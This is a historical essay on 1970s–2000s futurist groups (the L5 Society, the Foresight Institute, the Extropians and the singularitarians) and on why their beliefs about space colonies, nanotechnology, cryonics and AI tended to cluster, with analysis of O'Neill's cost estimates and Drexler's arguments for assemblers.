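# Earlier futurist communities as precedents for clustered beliefs about transformative technology

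## Who were these futurists, and what does it mean for beliefs to cluster?

From the mid-1970s to the mid-2000s, a few small groups, most of them American and many Californian, campaigned for technologies that nobody could yet build. They wanted cities in orbit, machines that assemble goods atom by atom, an end to ageing, and computers more intelligent than people. Four groups did much of the organising. The L5 Society promoted space settlement, the Foresight Institute promoted nanotechnology, the Extropians supported nearly all of these goals, and the singularitarians prioritised artificial intelligence.

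In *California Dreamin’*, the historian W. Patrick McCray coined the word "visioneers" for the leaders of these futurists, because they backed their visions with detailed technical studies and sought money to carry them out. K. Eric Drexler, the best known of the nanotechnology advocates, called the method exploratory engineering, which means designing things that physical law seems to allow but present tools cannot build. McCray notes that such people usually asked whether a thing was possible and seldom whether it was needed or would make money. That habit matters when scoring their forecasts, because a sound argument that something can exist doesn't establish when it will arrive.

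### The four circles

Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, proposed in 1974 that people should live in large rotating habitats in open space, built from material mined on the Moon or the asteroids. Keith and Carolyn Henson, a couple who ran a small electronics firm in Tucson, Arizona, read his article and incorporated the L5 Society in August 1975. L5 is a region on the Moon's orbit where a colony could stay without burning fuel. Brandt-Erichsen (1994) recalls in *Brief History of the L5 Society* that the society promised in its first newsletter to disband one day at a mass meeting there, and that members really expected to live in space.

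Accounts differ on how large the society was. McCray says that it never had more than about 5,000 members. Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, gives 126 members in November 1975, about 3,000 in 1978 and about 9,500 in 1984. Brandt-Erichsen, a former officer, remembers a membership database of close to 10,000 around 1980. McCray's maximum fits the 1970s but is probably too low for later years. Michaud took his 1984 figure from a directory of space groups that Trudy Bell compiled at the time, so it is the safer figure for peak membership.

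Drexler had been O'Neill's first research assistant on space colonies. In 1986 he published *Engines of Creation* and founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, with his then wife, Christine Peterson. Their subject was molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build large products by placing molecules with atomic precision. It depends on the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that would position reactive molecules to build almost any stable structure, including copies of itself. This self-copying is the basis for both the promise of enormous, cheap output and the fear of grey goo, an accident in which self-copying machines consume the living world. Jim Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped launch Foresight, told McCray that the founders wanted it to be less like a mass movement than L5.

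The Extropians grew up around the magazine *Extropy*, whose title is a made-up opposite of entropy. Max More, a British philosophy graduate who had moved to Los Angeles, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue in 1988. More's version of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death, was strongly libertarian. An email list followed in 1991. More (1998), in the mailing-list post *Re: membership?*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, both date the Extropy Institute to 1992. *Next Steps*, the letter announcing the institute's closure, gives 1990, perhaps counting from an earlier and looser stage. The institute was tiny. The British journalist McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People* that it had about 360 paid-up members and that another 500 people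 followed the email list. Its 1997 conference drew 165 people.

Singularitarians expect a singularity, a point at which smarter-than-human intelligence would make the future change too fast or too strangely to foresee. They work to bring it about or make it safe. The March 1999 charter of their first mailing list, *LIST: Singularitarians*, states an interest in reaching it "as fast as possible". A second list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), opened in February 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The group had no membership roll comparable to L5's. Its members had a standing dispute over whether AI would go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within hours to months (a hard takeoff) or over years or decades (a soft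 takeoff).

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | O'Neill publishes "The Colonization of Space" in *Physics Today* |
| 1975 | The Hensons incorporate the L5 Society |
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*; he and Peterson found the Foresight Institute |
| 1987 | The L5 Society merges into the new National Space Society |
| 1988 | More and Bell launch *Extropy* |
| 1991 | The Extropians email list opens |
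| 1992 | More and Bell found the Extropy Institute (1990 by its closing letter) |
| 1999 | The Singularitarian mailing list opens |
| 2000 | SL4 opens; the Atkinses and Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute |
| 2006 | The Extropy Institute closes |

### The people they had in common

Drexler links three of the circles. He sat on L5's board, co-founded Foresight and gave the keynote speech at the Extropians' 1997 conference. Peterson lobbied Congress for L5 before she ran Foresight. Keith Henson, who co-founded L5, also wrote for the second issue of *Extropy*, according to the index on Reboil's *Extropy* page. Marvin Minsky, the artificial intelligence pioneer at MIT, wrote the introduction to *Engines of Creation*, served on Foresight's board and publicly supported cryonics, the storage of the dead at very low temperature in the hope that later technology can revive them.

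Yudkowsky did the same among the younger futurists. When his institute obtained charitable status, Foresight published the announcement on its site. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (Yudkowsky) introduces him as a Foresight senior associate. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) thanked the Extropy Institute for lending the server for the SL4 list's first live chat.

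McCray finds "considerable overlap" among the enthusiasts for space, nanotechnology and life extension. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and so writes partly as a participant, remembers the groups of the 1970s and 1980s as often isolated from one another, without a unified worldview until the Extropy Institute brought them together. They could both be right if a few dozen energetic people belonged to many groups while the ordinary member of a space chapter had never met a cryonicist. Still, the overlap was not confined to leaders. The Foresight Institute's *Archival site for L5 Society newsletters, history, images* notes that many in Foresight's community had been active in L5.

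### Belief bundles

A belief bundle is a set of separate claims that members of a group tend to accept or reject together. The claims are separate in the sense that someone could easily believe one and reject another. For example, a person could accept that a rotating space colony would hold together, which is a claim about steel and soil, but reject the claim about tissue that a frozen brain keeps its memories.

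Yet these claims were repeatedly promoted together. In the mid-1970s Timothy Leary, the psychologist and LSD advocate, was already touring with the slogan SMI2LE, which stood for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. A 1993 issue of the Extropians' magazine, whose contents survive in a listing of Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993), ran articles on electronic cash, technological self-transformation and molecular-scale computers within 47 pages. O'Neill was an exception. He wanted space colonies but kept his distance from Leary, so a person could evidently believe one of these claims without accepting the rest.

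Clustering has a simple statistical meaning. Two claims A and B cluster in a population when more people hold both than chance would give:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

Suppose that one engineer in ten thinks assemblers are feasible and one in ten thinks cryonics is worth paying for. If the two opinions were independent, about one engineer in a hundred would hold both. If the real figure is five in a hundred, the opinions are connected, and there are at least three possible explanations.

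One reason beliefs cluster is that one claim may logically imply another, or at least make it much more likely. Early cryonicists had little to say about how anyone would revive their patients. Then Drexler described molecular devices that could repair frozen cells one by one, and McCray records that the cryonics community was among the first to embrace the idea. A person who accepts assemblers has a reason to take cryonics more seriously, provided that freezing preserves whatever makes up a mind. This link runs mainly in one direction, because a successful thaw by some other method would provide almost no evidence about assemblers.

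Temperament may also explain the clustering, if the same kind of person finds both claims attractive whether or not they are logically connected. More described his own case this way to McClellan. As a teenager in 1970s Britain, he took up science fiction, libertarianism and life extension because they shared a theme of "overcoming limits and increasing freedom", including freedom from gravity and from death. His story fits McCray's broader account of people who recoiled from the decade's talk of limits to growth. But More was a movement's leader telling a reporter from memory why his movement's ideas belong together, which makes his account weaker evidence.

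The remaining possible explanation is the group's influence on its members. Members may give attention, friendship and standing to people who hold the whole set of beliefs, and withhold them from people who accept only half. McClellan found that Extropians had their own handshake, vocabulary and upbeat surnames, and one member's published list of five things to do against entropy included getting a cryonics contract. These details don't prove that members were under pressure to conform. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), an admiring essay, instead credits the community with blunt, good-faith criticism and a willingness to revise its views. Pressure to conform and open criticism could have coexisted if members argued fiercely about how uploading (transferring a mind to a computer) would work but rarely about whether anyone should want it.

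These explanations have different consequences when a forecast fails. If logic held the beliefs together, the failure of assemblers should count against only the claims that rested on assemblers. If a shared temperament did, the failure reflects on people with that temperament, and may also cast doubt on their judgement about subjects unrelated to nanotechnology. If the group rewarded members for sharing the beliefs, researchers should examine how any later community treats members who dissent.

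| Evidence | Logic predicts | Temperament predicts | Group reward predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people took up the second claim | After they met the argument linking it to the first, in or out of the group | Often before they joined | After they joined |
| Who holds both claims | Anyone who accepts the premise, hostile outsiders included | Similar people who have never met | Members far more than similar non-members |
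| What people do when one claim fails | Lower their confidence in whatever depended on it | Keep the hope and look for another route to it | Keep or drop claims in step with the group |

The evidence will be messier than the table. A cryonicist who joins the Extropians and then comes to believe in assemblers fits both logic and group reward, and only the reasons the person gives, or what they do after leaving the group, could separate the two. Foresight's founders first looked for members in the space movement because they knew people there, so part of the overlap reflects only who knew whom. The groups' own records are also biased, because they show people who joined and rarely those who believed in space colonies, heard about cryonics and decided not to join. Comparing members with similar outsiders would help a great deal, but such comparisons are scarce.

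The written record is at least large. A LessWrong post from March 2026, *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, introduced a searchable archive of about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Anyone willing to search it can check who believed what, and when.

### Today's AI risk camps

The current argument over AI has brought the old messages new readers. Today's AI risk camps group people by how likely they think AI catastrophe is and what they want done about it. People at one end think catastrophe is likely and want development halted; Yudkowsky is now among the best known of them. People at the other end expect abundance and want development sped up. Many in between want AI built, but more slowly or under stricter rules. These positions look like bundles too, since views on how fast AI will improve, whether anyone can control it and what governments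 should do are separate but often held together.

All sides can draw support from the older circles, which are a possible reference class, meaning a set of past cases judged similar enough to a present one to help predict how it will turn out. Defenders point to the circles' foresight. *The Future Is Extropian* traces later work to an email list where Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney tested ideas on one another. In the discussion under the 2026 archive post, a veteran of the list says some of its predictions have started to come true, citing self-improving AI. Optimists can claim the Extropians as forerunners because of their confidence in technology, and pessimists can do so because of their early attention to superintelligence.

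Critics point out that nobody built the colonies or the assemblers. McCray, who is more sympathetic than most, writes that the visioneers' futures "did not unfold as they predicted or hoped". He also calls later transhumanist scenarios a form of secular millenarianism, a non-religious version of the belief that an imminent, total transformation of the world will end its present evils. Critics can cite three decades of undelivered marvels against people who now promise abundance. They can also answer people who now fear extinction by citing grey goo, the earlier fear that self-replicating machines would consume the planet, which has not come true.

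## How did space-settlement campaigning lead to nanotechnology advocacy?

In March 1972 the Club of Rome, a think tank of businessmen, scientists and officials, released *The Limits to Growth*, which used computer models from MIT to argue that population and industry could not keep growing on a finite planet. McCray notes that scientists and economists attacked the methods, but the report still set off a fierce argument over whether governments should hold the economy steady, regulate population and perhaps curtail personal freedoms.

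Gerard O'Neill answered that industry need not stay on the planet. He had been exploring the idea since before the 1972 report. In 1969 he asked his best physics students at Princeton whether a planet's surface is the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. The report gave him an argument to oppose and a public purpose for what had been a classroom exercise. In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, O'Neill (1975) estimated that a few large asteroids held enough material for colonies with more than ten thousand times the Earth's land area.

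### A colony for the price of Apollo

O'Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, described pairs of rotating cylinders with soil, lakes and towns on their inner walls. Rotation takes the place of gravity. For people at the wall to feel their normal weight, a cylinder of radius R must turn once in a time

T = 2π √(R/g)

where g is the acceleration of gravity on Earth, 9.8 metres per second squared. A radius of 3,200 metres gives one turn in just under two minutes. The shell must hold in the air and carry the weight of the soil, and O'Neill calculated that cables made from 1920s steel could do both.

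The harder problem was getting the material to L5. O'Neill's first colony, a smaller model for 10,000 people, would weigh 500,000 tons. He proposed to take 98 per cent of it from the Moon, because moving a kilogram to L5 takes less than a twentieth as much energy from there as from Earth. Rockets would have to lift only the remaining 10,000 tons or so from Earth. An electromagnetic track on the lunar surface, which he later called a mass driver, would throw the lunar soil into space.

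O'Neill put the cost at $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than Apollo. More than half of that, $17.3 billion, would pay for carrying freight and people from Earth. He priced freight to L5 at $425 a pound, just above the range that colleagues at NASA and Princeton had estimated for reusable rockets with Space Shuttle engines, so he probably considered his estimate cautious.

That launch price was the assumption that failed. The Space Review, an online magazine, compared O'Neill's later figure for reaching low Earth orbit with a price of about $10,000 a pound, almost 25 times as high. If the same error applied to all the transport in the 1974 budget, transport would cost about $430 billion and the colony about $446 billion, or more than thirteen Apollos. Gordon Woodcock, a Boeing engineer who was L5's president in 1984, conceded in *Economics on the Space Frontier* that flying one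 person to low orbit still cost far more than a million dollars.

The planners also overestimated how often the Shuttle would fly. Brandt-Erichsen recalls that the most detailed plan, from a 1977 NASA summer study, assumed 60 flights a year. The Shuttle flew 135 missions in thirty years. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, an MIT study, called for 1,764 Shuttle missions for one colony, which would have taken 29 years even at 60 flights a year.

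O'Neill gave up the $30 billion figure within a year. It was based on a spartan project with no crew rotation and little resupply. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, using more generous assumptions, estimated $200 billion and then $140 billion. By July 1975 O'Neill was telling Congress that the cost might be $100 billion, give or take $50 billion. *A Survey of SPS* (1976), an outside review of solar power satellites, noted that published estimates varied widely and did not always make clear what they included.

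Solar power satellites were supposed to pay for the whole settlement programme. These large orbiting collectors would receive nearly continuous sunlight and send energy to the ground as microwaves. Colonists would build them from lunar material, avoiding most of the launch cost. O'Neill calculated that the benefits would be 2.7 times the costs at an interest rate of 10 per cent, but only about equal to them at 13 per cent. He also warned that stretching out the programme would be disastrous. The plan therefore needed low interest rates and a fast schedule as well as cheap rockets.

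Cheap launches alone might not have made space settlement economical. Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), a blog that reviewed O'Neill's book *The High Frontier*, points out that farming poor land on Earth costs less than building greenhouses, and greenhouses cost less than farms in space. On this view, settlement makes economic sense only if space offers a large special advantage. O'Neill proposed sunlight as that advantage, so his case depended heavily on the power satellites.

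### The people who expected to go

The L5 Society began with roughly 30 members paying $20 each, according to Mark Hopkins, one of its leaders, in the National Space Society's *The Merger*. McCray reports that more than two-thirds of the members were under 35, most were single men, and about 70 per cent had college degrees. *The Conquest of the Future*, a review of McCray's later book in *Reason*, adds that they were largely white and lived mainly in the Sun Belt.

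The same review gives a membership of 4,000 in 1981, so probably much of the growth to the 1984 peak came later. Michaud describes a successful direct-mail campaign among science fiction readers in those years. Brandt-Erichsen, writing for the National Space Society, remembered a database of nearly 10,000 names as early as 1980. It may have included people who never joined L5, since Michaud reports that L5's organisers borrowed other groups' mailing lists that year and worked from about 18,000 names.

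The members were politically mixed and agreed on little besides space. Surveys found an unusually high share of libertarians, but several leaders came from the environmental and anti-war movements, and supporters ranged from Timothy Leary to the conservative senator Barry Goldwater. Many members wanted to go to space themselves, and the projected dates for settlement made that seem realistic.

| Forecast | Who made it | Date | Outcome |
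|---|---|---|---|
| First colony, 10,000 people | O'Neill, 1974 | 1988 at the earliest | Not built |
| Colony of 10,000 at L5 or on the Moon | John Yardley of NASA, 1976 | 1990, given public support | Not built |
| Three power satellites made from lunar material | NASA summer study, 1977 | 1992 | Not built |
| Colony of at least 200,000 people | O'Neill, 1974 | 2008 at the earliest | Not built |
| "I probably won't die on this planet" | Drexler, 1977 | His own lifetime | Open |

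Yardley was NASA's associate administrator for space flight, so the optimism extended beyond enthusiasts. His forecast and O'Neill's were also conditional. O'Neill called his dates the earliest possible, and the public money never came, so a defender can fairly blame the missed dates on the lack of funding. That defence doesn't apply to the predicted launch price, because NASA did build the Shuttle and its flights were expensive.

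Many of these dates also fell within the forecasters' expected lifetimes. McCray told Keith Cooper, a science editor who reviewed his book, that O'Neill and Drexler "imagined futures that they themselves would be able to partake in". In McCray's account, visioneers work on futures more than two or three years away but much nearer than two or three centuries. They also build and protect a community around the vision, which partly distinguishes them from armchair futurists. A forecaster who hopes to benefit personally has a motive to choose an early date. But O'Neill derived his dates from a construction schedule that others could check, and its weak point was a cost estimate that much of the aerospace profession shared.

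### The Moon Treaty and the power satellites

In 1978 L5's leaders learned of a draft United Nations treaty on the Moon that declared its resources a common heritage. Drexler and others feared this would discourage private mining. They also thought the treaty permitted warrantless searches of space facilities, which alarmed people who hoped to live in them.

The L5 Society hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who was already fighting similar rules on seabed mining in the Law of the Sea treaty. Ratiner trained volunteers, including Drexler and Christine Peterson, to brief congressional staff. In November 1979 two senior senators, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, urged the Secretary of State not to sign the Moon Treaty. The State Department suspended action on the treaty, and the United States never signed it.

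L5 members counted this as their first great victory, but Michaud concludes that members of Congress were mainly protecting seabed mining and that the treaty had few organised supporters. The space writer Thomas Heppenheimer, an early L5 activist, called the society "the tail on a very large dog".

The next campaign showed that the society could do little without such allies. In 1980 the Carter administration dropped $5.5 million for further studies of power satellites. L5 recruited 500 to 700 volunteers, who phoned other members and asked them to call Washington. They won over two authorising committees, but a House appropriations subcommittee rejected the funding. Michaud concludes that people organise more readily against a threat than for something as remote as living in space. The defeat also deprived O'Neill's plan of its expected source of income, and L5's literature mentioned colonies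 less often afterwards.

### Weapons as a way into space

Some members looked to the military as another customer. Keith Henson had already pointed out in the society's newsletter in May 1976 that a solar power satellite could also run lasers to shoot down missiles. *Forces of darkness and light*, a Space Review article summarising research by the historian Peter Westwick, says he raised the subject "with considerable reluctance". Two months later a reader objected that most members would not favour military uses of space colonies.

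By June 1979 Keith Henson had lost his reluctance and was proposing that the armed forces pay for "space forts", armed stations made of asteroid or lunar material. He reasoned that setting up a fort's supply line would complete most of the work needed to build a colony. Carolyn Henson, who had protested against the Vietnam War, endorsed missile-defence lasers in 1981. Michaud quotes Keith Henson as writing in 1983 that hitching a ride with the military "may not be very dignified, but it beats walking".

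Others had joined to escape conflicts on Earth. After President Reagan announced his missile-defence programme in March 1983, the dispute grew so bitter that some members feared an open split at the society's convention in April 1984. L5 probably had little influence on the programme. Westwick finds no evidence from the time that a space-policy council supported by L5 played a direct part in Reagan's decision, although he thinks the enthusiasts helped prepare public opinion.

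### From orbit to atoms

McCray dates Drexler's turn to nanotechnology to the late 1970s, when L5 was still growing, so nanotechnology did not simply revive a defeated movement. Drexler had read a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman on making things at very small scales, and he was following progress in protein engineering. He was still lobbying for the power satellites in 1980, a year before he published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In it, he argued that engineers who learned to design proteins could make molecular devices, use those to build better machines, and eventually produce materials to "complex atomic specifications".

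Space-settlement advocates brought to nanotechnology a way of thinking about growth. O'Neill's colonies would use local material and free sunlight to build more colonies, and in 1974 he assumed that their number would double every six years. Molecular assemblers would similarly build more assemblers from atoms, but far faster. Anyone persuaded by O'Neill's arithmetic already accepted that a small self-copying industry could become enormous. They only had to be convinced that the copying could happen at molecular scale, though this was a much larger step in chemistry than in economics.

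In June 1989 Keith Henson posted an essay, *MegaScale Engineering and Nanotechnology* (Henson, 1989), to the Usenet discussion group sci.nanotech, addressed to his fellow space activists. It had taken him years to accept that no more than a handful of them were likely to reach space by the usual methods. He thought that route kept receding, probably beyond his natural lifetime, while the nanotechnology breakthrough seemed close, though he gave no date for it.

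Henson started from the fact that industry in rich countries doubles in about 20 years, while microbes in good conditions double in about 20 minutes. He supposed that assemblers might copy themselves as fast as microbes, then allowed for design, transport and other delays by making the doubling time for the whole economy 10,000 times longer. The economy would still double about every 139 days. At that rate, wealth would grow a millionfold in under eight years, compared with about 400 years for ordinary industry.

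People that rich could buy their own passage and would not need a government to send them. Henson thought assemblers would also solve the problem of time, because they could make machines that repair cells and so reverse ageing. Anyone who died too early could wait in cryonic storage. He expected starships to leave the solar system within ten years of the breakthrough. The numbers depend on the first assumption, that artificial assemblers would match microbes in speed and size, which Henson supported mainly by pointing out that microbes exist.

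The essay is unusually good evidence of how a belief bundle forms because it explains the links between the beliefs. Assemblers made space travel, long life and cryonics look like parts of one project, and that connection is logical. But the wish to live in space came first and persisted as the proposed means changed from power satellites to space forts to assemblers. Henson said he kept working on space politics because he still wanted to go to space. His support for each of these means seems to have come more from a lasting temperament than from reasoning from neutral premises.

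One founder's account cannot show how many others followed. Citizendium's *L5 Society*, an unsourced encyclopedia entry, reports a consensus among early activists by the late 1990s that a serious human presence in space was unlikely before the singularity. Brandt-Erichsen clearly did not share this view. In 1994 he was still an officer of the National Space Society, L5's successor, and described space settlement as inevitable.

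### What Foresight's founders took from L5

Peterson, who had a chemical engineering degree from MIT, came to nanotechnology with Drexler after years of work for L5. Jim Bennett had admired O'Neill, the novelist Robert Heinlein and libertarian politics as a student in Michigan. After moving to California, he joined L5 and co-founded a private rocket company. Bennett told McCray that when the three of them set up the Foresight Institute, they treated L5 and O'Neill's Space Studies Institute as "a mine for lessons learned rather than an exact template".

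Drexler promoted nanotechnology in some of the same ways O'Neill had promoted space settlement. O'Neill presented his case in a technical journal and then in a popular book, and in 1977 he started a non-profit institute to direct private donations to research. Drexler also published in a journal before writing a popular book, and Foresight too was a non-profit that relied on private donors and kept in touch with supporters through a newsletter.

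The founders did not copy L5's mass membership. According to the National Space Society's *The Space Movement*, L5 had modelled itself on the Sierra Club, the American conservation group, with internal democracy and strong chapters. By 1984 it had more than 70 chapters, and Hopkins estimated that 300 members were volunteering at least 20 hours a week. A large membership mattered to L5 because it wanted Congress to spend public money.

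But the L5 Society was open to everyone, so it could not choose who represented it. In 1976 Henson complained in the newsletter about "groupies" who gave the cause a bad name with journalists and officials. Carolyn Henson remembered people arriving at the Tucson office with all their possessions, and telling one of them that she couldn't turn a pool table into a starship. O'Neill worried about bad publicity and kept his distance from the society his work had inspired. Drexler and Peterson had seen these troubles firsthand. The only reason Bennett gave for designing their organisation differently was that they wanted one "to deal with the ideas", but they probably also wanted to avoid L5's reputation.

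Staying small did not let Drexler keep control of his ideas. McCray told Cooper that people who publicise a vision must accept that others will distort and modify it. McCray thought O'Neill seemed to accept this more easily than Drexler did, perhaps because nanotechnology had real funding at stake.

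## How did the Foresight Institute form and defend a shared view of nanotechnology?

Most of the ideas that the Foresight Institute promoted came from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler began with the proteins in living cells and concluded that manufactured goods could become nearly free, ageing bodies could be repaired and space travel could become cheap. Readers who accepted the whole argument adopted a bundle of beliefs along with the reasons for it. Some of those reasons are strong, but several steps in the argument depend on assumptions that the earlier steps do not establish.

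### From proteins to spacecraft

Living cells already contain molecular machines. Ribosomes read instructions from a strand of RNA and link amino acids into proteins in the specified order, and some bacteria swim by turning a protein motor. Drexler took these examples as proof that physical law allows programmable machines of molecular size, and that heat and radiation need not ruin them. The DNA-copying machinery in some cells corrects its own mistakes and makes less than one error in 100 billion operations.

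Engineers would next have to design new proteins. In 1986 nobody could predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some biochemists had little hope of designing new ones soon. Drexler replied that engineers could choose chains that fold predictably and leave the natural ones to scientists. This required skills that engineers did not yet have, but they later developed them. Drexler (2006) reported in the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, that designing and making a new protein now took a few weeks.

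Proteins stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook, so Drexler wanted to use them to build machines, called assemblers, from tougher materials such as diamond. He conceded in his notes that assemblers could not build everything that could exist, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, points out. Biology also provides weaker evidence for assemblers than for protein machines, because molecular machines in cells make proteins but, as Drexler acknowledged, no cell makes diamond fibre.

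The step from assemblers to abundance rests on arithmetic. An assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could move about fifty million times as fast, so Drexler considered a million operations a second a modest goal. He assumed that a complete self-copying system would contain a billion atoms:

copying time = 1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

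If the machines doubled in number about every 17 minutes, one would become 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion, in ten hours. Raw materials would run out well before the numbers became astronomical, but a factory owner would need only a few tons of assemblers. Drexler imagined them growing a rocket engine in a vat in less than a day, with almost no human labour. The engine would weigh less than a tenth of the usual amount.

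Spaceflight would then become easy, since diamond-based materials would be about fifty times as strong as the Shuttle's aluminium for the same weight. Drexler told the space movement that present technology could open the frontier "but we won't", because assemblers and automated engineering would arrive first and do it better. Automated engineering meant artificial intelligence that could design things, a different technology that might have come much earlier or later than assemblers.

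Medical uses of nanotechnology require still more assumptions. Drexler expected molecular machines to enter cells and repair them, but this would first require knowing what a healthy cell should look like and how to recognise damage. Cryonics depends in turn on cell repair. In the chapter on biostasis, his word for a reversible halt to metabolism, Drexler wrote that the success of present methods "depends entirely on whether future techniques will be able to reverse the process". Even excellent repair machines could not restore memories that freezing had destroyed.

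| Step | Main support | Inference or separate bet? |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines can work | Ribosomes, enzymes, bacterial motors | Neither; biologists had observed them |
| Engineers can design new proteins | Early success with short chains | Separate bet, since won |
| Protein machines can build assemblers from tougher materials | Known chemistry; comparison with enzymes and machine tools | Separate bet |
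| Assemblers can copy themselves quickly | Scaling arithmetic; bacteria | Inference, if assemblers work as described |
| Goods become very cheap | Little labour, common raw materials | Inference |
| Spaceflight becomes easy | Strong, light materials | Inference, plus a bet on automated design |
| Machines can repair cells and reverse ageing | Disease and ageing involve misplaced atoms | Separate bet on biological knowledge |
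| Doctors can revive cryonics patients | Cell repair | Inference, plus a bet that freezing preserves the mind |

Revival depends on assemblers, cell repair and adequate freezing, none of which is settled. A reader who gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones succeed, should put the chance of revival at only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Marvin Minsky raised the general problem in his foreword, where he compared forecasting to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning". He thought Drexler had met it by supporting each important conclusion in several ways. That is a fair answer for assemblers, which engineers might reach through proteins or by using larger machines to build smaller ones, but a second route to assemblers would not make it more likely that a brain had been frozen well enough to repair.

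Minsky also warned that everyone has wishes that bias their thinking. Drexler said in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk to a life-extension festival in May 1985, that he had started by asking, as an engineer, what would be possible, rather than by wishing for indefinite life and then looking for a way to get it. If so, his route differed from that of Keith Henson, who wanted to live in space and changed his mind about how to get there. Drexler's account is plausible for his ideas about proteins and assemblers, though he had hoped to leave the planet himself since the 1970s.

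### How exploratory engineering was supposed to work

Drexler thought that he could reason about machines nobody could build because engineers need less knowledge than scientists. A physicist wants the exact law. A bridge designer needs only an inequality:

stress in the cable < stress that breaks the cable

The designer doesn't need to know either number as long as the gap between them is wide. Exploratory engineering uses such gaps to allow for what nobody yet knows. For example, Drexler estimated that the parts of a self-copying system would total fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion.

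Drexler illustrated the method's limits with Leonardo da Vinci. Leonardo drew ball bearings and gears that craftsmen could not make for centuries, and the designs worked because he understood geometry and leverage. His flying machines could never have flown, because nobody then understood aerodynamics. Drexler believed that molecular engineers were closer to Leonardo with his gears, because they had chemistry and quantum mechanics to work from. Many of the chemists who later objected thought, in effect, that his designs were more like the flying machines.

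The method also separates what is possible from when it will happen. Drexler wrote that engineers "cannot accurately predict when a technology will be developed", and gave the Shuttle's cost and launch date as examples. Yet he also called the emergence of assemblers almost inevitable, because companies and armies would compete to build them. That is a prediction about institutions, so adding safety margins to a molecular design does not make it more reliable. But it gave Foresight its purpose. If firms designed products before the first assembler existed, the change might come very suddenly, and people who had thought about it in advance would be better prepared.

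### A common text and the people who shared it

McCray calls groups like the Foresight Institute "textual communities". Their members develop a common picture of the future by sharing a core set of writings and citing them in newsletters, articles and emails. *Engines of Creation* was the core text for nanotechnology, and *Time* called it the "bible of nanotechnologists".

A common text saves members from arguing about the basics at every meeting, but it can also lead them to treat questions as settled that outsiders consider open. The science journalist Simson Garfinkel encountered the Nanotechnology Study Group as a student at MIT. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) recalled that its members were computer scientists and that none were chemists or physicists. He recalled that they assumed that if one drawing of a molecular gear didn't work, another would, and preferred to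 discuss what the machines would do to medicine, industry and war.

Foresight kept its supporters in touch through newsletters and briefing papers. Those who promised five years of support became Senior Associates and attended small annual gatherings. The title evidently mattered to them, since one supporter ended an email by saying he was proud to be Senior Associate number nine of a related institute.

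The first Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology, held in Palo Alto in October 1989, brought this community together with working scientists. According to the Foresight Institute's retrospective *1989*, 150 invited participants came from three continents, including researchers from IBM, Bell Labs, DuPont and the University of Tokyo. Tracy Handel of DuPont presented a protein designed from scratch, and John Foster of IBM showed that his laboratory could pin single molecules to a surface. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who became Drexler's closest technical ally, discussed how to control self-copying systems. Other speakers covered life extension, secrecy and economics.

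Foresight is proud that it included the social consequences from the start. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) was less admiring, noting that more than half of the talks dealt with policy, computing theory, social effects or Drexler's own ideas. Both descriptions fit the programme. The retrospective also quotes the futurist Peter Schwartz, whose firm, Global Business Network, had co-sponsored the conference. He predicted that people would look back on it as "a seminal event".

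In 1993 Foresight also began awarding the Feynman Prizes, named after the physicist whose 1959 talk had influenced Drexler. According to the Foresight Institute, the first went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at Caltech, for a computer model of a molecular tool that removes hydrogen atoms. The second, in 1995, went to the chemist Nadrian Seeman, who had built cubes and other shapes out of DNA. Seeman's work was valuable whether or not anyone ever made an assembler, so the prize rewarded good science while presenting it as progress towards Foresight's goal. A separate Grand Prize of $250,000, established in 1996, required the winner to demonstrate a working nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale computing device. Nobody had done so when Foresight wrote its thirty-year history.

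Foresight's money came largely from people in the software industry. Early donors included Mitch Kapor of Lotus, the spreadsheet company, and John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold computer-aided design programs. Walker expected engineers to need similar programs for molecules. Jim Von Ehr, a software entrepreneur, and Marc Arnold, who ran a telecommunications firm, funded the Grand Prize. Jim Bennett told McCray that the typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his employer went public, and then gave Foresight a few thousand.

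Christine Peterson told McCray that programmers liked nanotechnology because they were used to controlling discrete things and loved the thought "that they could do with atoms what you can do with bits". Merkle said much the same to MIT Technology Review, adding that "you can do it on a computer". This may also explain why chemists were harder to persuade. A molecule that holds together in a simulation still has to be made, whereas a program that runs correctly in a test is nearly a finished product. Sceptical chemists mostly doubted that anybody could push the atoms into place. *Nanotech*, a *Wired* article (Platt, 1993), reported that they admitted the simulated bearings and gears would work if somebody could do so.

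### Arguments with the critics

Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and one of Foresight's first board members, met Garfinkel in January 1990 and learned that he didn't believe in nanotechnology. Brand invited him to write an article explaining why. *Whole Earth Review* published it that summer as part of a debate in which Garfinkel and Drexler each took two turns.

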